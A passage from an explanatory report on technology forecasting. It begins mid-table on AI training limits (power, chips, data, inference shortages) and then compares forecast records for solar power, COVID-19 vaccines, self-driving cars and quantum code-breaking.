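| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 |
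| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | – | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency is the unavoidable delay when signals pass through a model's layers and between chips. Larger models have more layers and need more steps in sequence, so at some size the training run would take too long, no matter how many chips the developer had.

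Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts with its supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. If the fourfold trend continued, a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

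Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 gigawatts going to uses other than AI. The leading company could put about a quarter of the remaining 30 gigawatts, or 8 gigawatts, into a single training run. The trend therefore looked feasible, but by only a small margin. Epoch AI expected power to become the first constraint and chips the second.

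### Two years later

The assumptions about power look cautious so far. They imply that AI data centres in North America would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts by July. Both figures are global, so the comparison with North America is rough.

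Single sites have also grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in June 2025. If the doubling continued, one site would reach the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s around the end of 2028, enough for a training run on the 2030 trend. A shortage of electricity could still prevent this. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, and the largest American power station has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts.

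Chip supply has grown within the range Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI had assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. By its later count, capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can therefore stay on their old trend of fourfold growth a year only if the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips or use them for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of AI computing power in 2025, so their combined share could grow three- to fivefold at most.

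The 2024 analysis named high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in AI chips, as one of the main limits on chip production. It also noted that manufacturers were expanding supply largely by taking capacity away from ordinary memory. Ordinary memory then ran short. Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, reports that the price of one common type rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 that December. He expects shortages to worsen through 2026 and 2027 and to ease in 2028, when new factories open. This is one blogger's forecast, but the price rise is hard to explain without a real shortage.

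Money may also become a limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, as Epoch AI had projected. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, which would make them depend more on investors' confidence. The 2024 analysis left open whether companies would be willing to pay for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

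### A shortage for users

The clearest shortage of 2026 was in inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, running a large open model, could produce between 500 million tokens per second for requests with very long inputs and 20 billion for short ones. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so a shortage was either close or already under way.

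Some signs of a compute shortage had appeared. Developers had run into usage limits and blocks on third-party tools, which Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, discusses in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. By November, Epoch AI found that capacity for AI agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Efficiency gains were therefore closing part of the gap between capacity and demand, but not enough to keep up with demand's tenfold growth.

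This shortage limits how much people can use AI, but there is no clear evidence that it has delayed improvements in the best models. It could do so indirectly if companies moved computing power from training to serving paying customers. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates assume that the leading company will devote about 80% of its computing power to training. If that share fell to 40%, the largest training run would be half the size, which is another six-month delay on the trend of fourfold growth a year.

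A shortage of chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, kept the manufacturer TSMC from producing as many AI chips as its customers wanted in 2023 and 2024. This probably slowed progress. But the measured trends already include any slowdown, so a forecaster who added a further delay for the shortage would have counted it twice.

| Predicted limit | Expected date | Position in late 2026 |
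|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out | 2024 | Misjudged, since filtered web text was also useful |
| Pretraining stops delivering large gains | Late 2024 | Developers worked around it with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| All useful public text runs out | 2028 | Too early to score |
| Power, then chips, limit training runs | 2030 | Too early to score, with supply roughly on track |
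| Compute for users falls short of demand | Soon after May 2026 | Some limits on use, no clear delay to capabilities |

None of these is a clear case of a limit arriving when predicted and pushing the best models below their earlier trend. The third and fourth could still become one.

### Compute for experiments

AI systems that do AI research may themselves run short of computing power, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the feedback from better algorithms to further improvements as:

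E = a + b × c

A 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI c% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up further improvements by b%. The term a covers everything else about the state of the algorithms, including how new ideas tend to get harder to find. If E is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b and c are both 0.8, which makes E 1.14. If the AI researchers then have to wait for chips to run their experiments, b might fall to 0.5. E would drop to 0.9, and the acceleration would fade. A shortage of chips to run the AI researchers themselves could have the same effect.

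METR's study of Anthropic found that progress sped up without faster growth in computing power, which is some evidence that this limit has not yet taken effect. But Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year, so the study can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has always depended on growing computing power, and that a shortage of electricity or capital could restrict it in future.

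### Why the next limit may be different

This record is too short to justify ignoring warnings about shortages. If developers had got past three limits out of three, Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts, would give them an 80% chance of getting past the next one and a 20% chance of stalling. The rule also assumes that all the limits are alike.

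Getting around one shortage can bring another closer. Developers dealt with the shortage of text by using more computing power, both to generate training data and to let models reason for longer. Reasoning models produce many more tokens per answer, which probably contributed to the shortage of inference capacity in 2026. Developers have no similar way around a shortage of electricity, except to use less of it.

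Warnings can also lead people to remove the limits they describe, which makes a useful warning inaccurate as a forecast. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year until 2026. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant, and OpenAI paid publishers such as *Time* and *The Atlantic* for text. These companies may have been responding to prices and their own plans rather than to published forecasts, but added supply makes forecasts of a shortage less accurate in either case.

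Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training text would run out around 2028 if then-current trends continued, but they thought developers would probably find alternatives first. Scoring the forecast fairly therefore means checking whether those trends continued and judging the prediction about alternatives separately.

A warning can do more to prevent a shortage when new supply is quick to build. Epoch AI estimated that developers could obtain far more power than its forecasts assumed if they planned three to five years ahead, so a warning in 2024 left enough time to build gas and solar plants before 2030. American transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, so a line proposed in response to that warning would typically not be ready by then.

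## What do solar power, vaccines, self-driving cars and quantum computing show?

Several of the dates forecasters have set for AI shortages are still in the future, but other technologies have longer records. Many experts expected solar power to get cheaper more slowly than it did, and a COVID-19 vaccine to take longer. Companies and analysts promised self-driving cars years too early. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break commonly used encryption, but experts now think one is much more likely within ten years than they did in 2024.

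### Solar power

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Since 1980, solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far anyone should trust a trend like this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

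yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect because costs are expected to return to the line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent because the next change starts from the current cost.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take today's value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The squared error they expect, measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, averages:

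[(m − 1) / (m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ accounts for future shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for uncertainty about the typical size of the shocks. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five years of data, the second bracket is 20 + 80, so most of the error comes from the estimated drift. With 33 years of data, it is 20 + 12. METR's trend since 2024 has a very short record, which is a reason not to extend it for a decade.

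Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the six most recent annual figures at the date of the forecast. The errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for these runs matched the errors well.

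The test makes trend extrapolation look somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the earlier date could not have been sure which group her technology would join.

For solar modules, the drift was −0.10 and the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was 0.15. The median forecast for 2030 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents a watt. With the allowance for runs, the standard deviation of the log price in 2030 is about 1.03. That gives a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. An error of 1.03 equals about ten years of progress at the average rate, so even with 33 years of data, a forecast of when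 modules will reach 15 cents could easily be off by a decade.

### Experts against trend lines

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend forecasts with expert forecasts from structured interviews and surveys for six energy technologies. They checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast date. The four trend models projected costs from how they had changed either over time or as installed capacity grew.

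CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that the models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' 90% ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident.

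However, the trend models also underestimated how fast costs would fall. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from every method were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would mean the errors share a cause.

Basing forecasts on cumulative production instead of time alone would not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that the production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate. Both methods usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

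The comparison doesn't record the experts' reasons, so we can't tell from it whether they thought too much about obstacles. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz another explanation, that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in price over ten years, even though the price of solar had already fallen that much in that time. Many projections still seem too cautious. *Clean technology cost projections*, a paper from October 2025, cites recent studies that found this for solar power and batteries in particular.

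In early 2021, a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, sharply raised its price. Solar prices, which had been falling, rose slightly. In Farmer and Lafond's model, this is a shock that makes every later price somewhat higher than it would have been. Such a shock delays a price milestone somewhat, and the delay would be longer only if the shortage also slowed the yearly decline in prices.

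Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology rather than its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex and customised a technology's components were. They then used the cost histories of technologies with similar ratings to forecast its costs. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

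### A vaccine in eleven months

For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) asked 28 vaccine specialists, with a median of 25 years in the field, when a vaccine would arrive. They did so in late June 2020. The table compares the specialists' typical answers, as Kish (2020) reports them in *McGill-CMU Study*, with what happened.

| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
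|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | By 10 December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021, when all US adults became eligible |

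High-risk people and the general public both got access to vaccines before the earliest date the specialists had forecast. American officials, who had spoken of early 2021, were closer.

Still, the specialists expected a vaccine far sooner than the usual wait of about ten years. They expected high-risk people to have one about 15 months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The actual wait was 11 months, so they had foreseen most of the acceleration.

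The specialists were cautious partly because they allowed for failure. The median specialist gave a 40% chance that the first large trial in the US or Canada would find no benefit. A forecaster who believes this should name a later date than she would if she knew the trial would succeed. If the trial does succeed, her date will look too late, even though she gave success a 60% chance.

But one failed trial would not necessarily have delayed the first vaccine by much, because many teams were competing. If five candidates each have an independent 40% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one works. Most of the actual candidates targeted the same protein on the virus, so their chances were not fully independent and the true figure would have been lower.

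*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2021) followed a smaller group of 10 experts and 11 of Metaculus's most successful forecasters through that summer, though only about 14 took part in each survey.

| Survey, 2020 | Question | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| June | Any approval in the US or EU | May 2021 |
| July | Any approval in the US or EU | April 2021 |
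| August | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 |
| September | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 |

American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December 2020. The forecasts improved, but the question changed in August, so it is hard to say by how much. The group was less accurate about how well a vaccine would work than about timing. In August its median forecast was 50% efficacy for a vaccine with emergency authorisation, but the Pfizer vaccine's efficacy was 95%. The experts' combined forecast was more accurate than the Metaculus forecasters' on both timing questions that could be scored, but less accurate on efficacy.

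Not every group underestimated the speed of progress. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020, and most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. The paper calls this "very optimistic", but a vaccine arrived about a year before that deadline.

McAndrew and colleagues suggest that the late forecasts came from relying on records of vaccines that had gone through the standard process. In that process each step waits for the one before, partly because each is expensive and most candidates fail. In 2020, developers and governments ran many of the steps at the same time:

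- Developers overlapped the phases of clinical trials, starting large trials while they were still following the volunteers in small ones.
- Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments carried much of the financial risk by funding production or ordering in advance.
- Regulators began reading data before the trials had finished. According to *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, American and European regulators took an average of 21 days to review a vaccine for emergency use.

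Suppose three steps take five, three and two years. They take ten years if done one after another, but five if done at the same time, because the longest step takes five. A forecaster who starts from the historical total of ten years and shortens each step by a fifth gets eight years, and misses the larger saving from doing the steps at the same time.

The efficacy trial, the longest step, also got shorter. Such a trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Developers had the money to recruit tens of thousands of people, and infections were rising fast in autumn 2020, so they didn't have to wait long for enough cases.

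### Self-driving cars

During the 2010s, test cars drove long distances on public roads with a person ready to take over. Many forecasts assumed that driverless cars would soon follow. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in large-scale ride-hailing service in 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In December 2025 Tesla was running a small pilot fleet in Austin, still with a safety monitor (S&P Global Mobility, 2025).

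Analysts made similar mistakes. METRO Magazine's *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S. could be in shared* (2017) reported research suggesting that shared self-driving electric cars could account for about a quarter of miles driven in the US by 2030. That date is four years away, but when about 1,500 robotaxis were operating in five cities, Goldman Sachs estimated that they made up less than 1% of the US ride-hailing market, which is only a small part of American driving. In a separate forecast, Goldman Sachs says advanced automation has spread more slowly than it expected in 2022 and blames technical limits and regulation.

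The self-driving demonstrations were real, but they were weak evidence about the remaining difficulty, which lay in rare situations. Suppose 1,000 different situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, each occur once in a million miles. A car then encounters one every 1,000 miles on average. A 100-mile demonstration has a 90% chance of encountering none, so a car that can't handle any of them will usually look flawless. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would encounter 200 a day. The demonstration would have gone well whether full service was three or fifteen years away, so its likelihood ratio for those two timelines was close to 1.

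Proving that self-driving cars are safe also takes a long time. If a car drives n miles without a certain kind of failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. American roads have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A developer's cars would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, on that evidence alone, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

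Expansion then goes city by city. A software update can improve every car at once, but operators still have to map and test each new area, set up depots and get permission from local or state authorities. Tesla had no permit in California to test driverless cars or charge for rides in them, so it offered a charter service with a driver. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* identifies the cost of software, local set-up and scaling as the main constraint, and forecasts large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

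These limits delayed wide use much more than first use. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. A forecaster in 2015 would have been right to expect such a service somewhere within five years, but badly wrong to expect it to be common by then.

LEAP's superforecasters expect slower growth than its experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that the median superforecaster expects self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expects 20%. If the share was 1% at the end of 2025, it would have to grow 52% a year to reach 8% by the end of 2030, and 82% a year to reach 20%.

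Goldman Sachs also forecasts 8%, with about 35,000 cars. At the same ratio, 20% would need nearly 90,000 cars. S&P Global Mobility expects Americans to buy about 85,000 autonomous vehicles in all of 2035, so its forecast is hard to reconcile with the LEAP experts'. But growth has been fast recently, and forecasters who remember the failed promises of the 2010s could now be too cautious. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts that the world's commercial fleet will grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to 6 million in 2035, almost doubling every year.

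### Quantum computers that break codes

RSA-2048, a code that protects much of the internet's traffic, is secure because ordinary computers can't find the prime factors of a 617-digit number, but a large enough quantum computer could. Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute in Canada has published an annual survey of experts on how likely someone is to build a machine that can do this in under 24 hours. The latest edition is Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

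Experts choose a probability band, such as 30% to 70%, and the survey averages their answers under a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of the bands. The table shows the estimated chance of such a machine within ten years. Its figures come from PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a consultant's review with the same title as the survey.

| Survey | Experts | Pessimistic reading | Optimistic reading |
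|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32 | 14% | 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% | 49% |

The odds rose by a factor of 2.4 on the pessimistic reading and 1.9 on the optimistic one. For a single forecaster, that would mean a likelihood ratio of about 2.

The experts pointed to two developments in particular, one of which was a demonstration by Google. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors. Engineers can correct these errors by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit over a grid of physical ones, but this helps only if the physical qubits are reliable enough. Otherwise, a bigger grid adds more errors. On Google's Willow chip, which the company announced in December 2024, a logical qubit on a seven-by-seven grid lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit.

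The other development reduced the size of the machine that a code-breaker would need. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, had estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits, each making an error about once in 1,000 operations. Their formula for the number of logical qubits, where n is the length of the key in bits, is:

3n + 0.002 × n × log₂ n

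For a 2048-bit key, this gives about 6,200 logical qubits, so the design uses more than 3,000 physical qubits for each logical one. In May 2025, Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* cut the number of physical qubits needed at least 20-fold through better algorithms and error correction, without assuming better hardware.

A 20-fold cut in the number of qubits required is equivalent to 4.3 doublings in machine size. If the largest machines doubled their number of qubits every year, the milestone would come a little over four years sooner, or nearly nine years sooner if they doubled it every two years. These figures ignore limits other than the number of qubits. Gidney's design also takes up to a week instead of eight hours, so a machine that only just met his estimate might fail the survey's 24-hour test.

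Some of the experts' shift would be expected even without news, because the ten-year window ends a year later in each survey. In the 2025 survey, the chance rises from 28–49% within ten years to 51–70% within 15, or by a little over four percentage points a year. If it rose at a similar rate in the 2024 survey, moving the window would account for about four points of the 14- or 15-point shift.

The panel also shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 26 in 2025. If three of the 26 each raised their estimate by 40 points, the average would rise by less than five, which only partly supports PostQuantum's argument that two or three people changing bands could produce a dramatic headline. A change in who answered could matter more. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca's company, evolutionQ, sells products that protect against quantum code-breaking.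 PostQuantum's author advises clients on the same threat.

The experts learned of both Willow and Gidney's paper before the same survey, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The experts' estimates also haven't moved steadily in one direction. The average odds they gave of a code-breaking machine by the mid-2030s dipped in 2022 and 2023, below those in the surveys of 2019 to 2021. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to scarcer investment and paused research after the pandemic.

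Newer results have already made the 2025 survey answers out of date. PostQuantum describes a design called Pinnacle, released after the survey closed, that would need fewer than 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions.

### Why the forecasts went wrong in different directions

The four technologies differ in how much forecasters could measure, how much harm an error does, and whether money could remove the main limit.

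| Technology | Record to extrapolate | Effect of an error | Could money remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Decades of prices | A faulty panel produces less electricity | Mostly, by building more factories |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Past vaccines, developed one step at a time | Serious, but trials could detect most problems before wide use | Largely, by paying for steps to run in parallel |
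| Self-driving cars | Many miles driven, but little data on rare situations | Can kill someone | Only partly |
| Code-breaking quantum computers | Few years of error-correction results | Ruins the calculation unless the machine corrects it | Not yet clear |

Solar panels are small, identical products that factories make by the million. Each batch gives manufacturers another chance to cut costs and forecasters another price to work from. So Meng and colleagues' trend models forecast lower costs in 2030 for technologies built from many similar units, and higher costs for the others.

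Nuclear power stations, by contrast, are large and few, and a serious fault in one is unacceptable. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. A forecaster who focused on the obstacles would have been more accurate than the experts.

Money helped the vaccine effort because governments could accept wasting doses of a failed vaccine, which would have cost far less than extra months of the pandemic. Self-driving companies also spent heavily, but much of that money could only buy more driving, and finding situations that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles. For quantum computers, the physicist Bill Coish said in the survey that the remaining limits are "primarily at the level of engineering", and he expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. That suggests money will help, though Gidney's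 saving came from a better method rather than a bigger machine.

These differences are easier to see in hindsight. In 2016, self-driving cars could have seemed like a problem that money would solve, because some of the world's richest companies were already funding their development.
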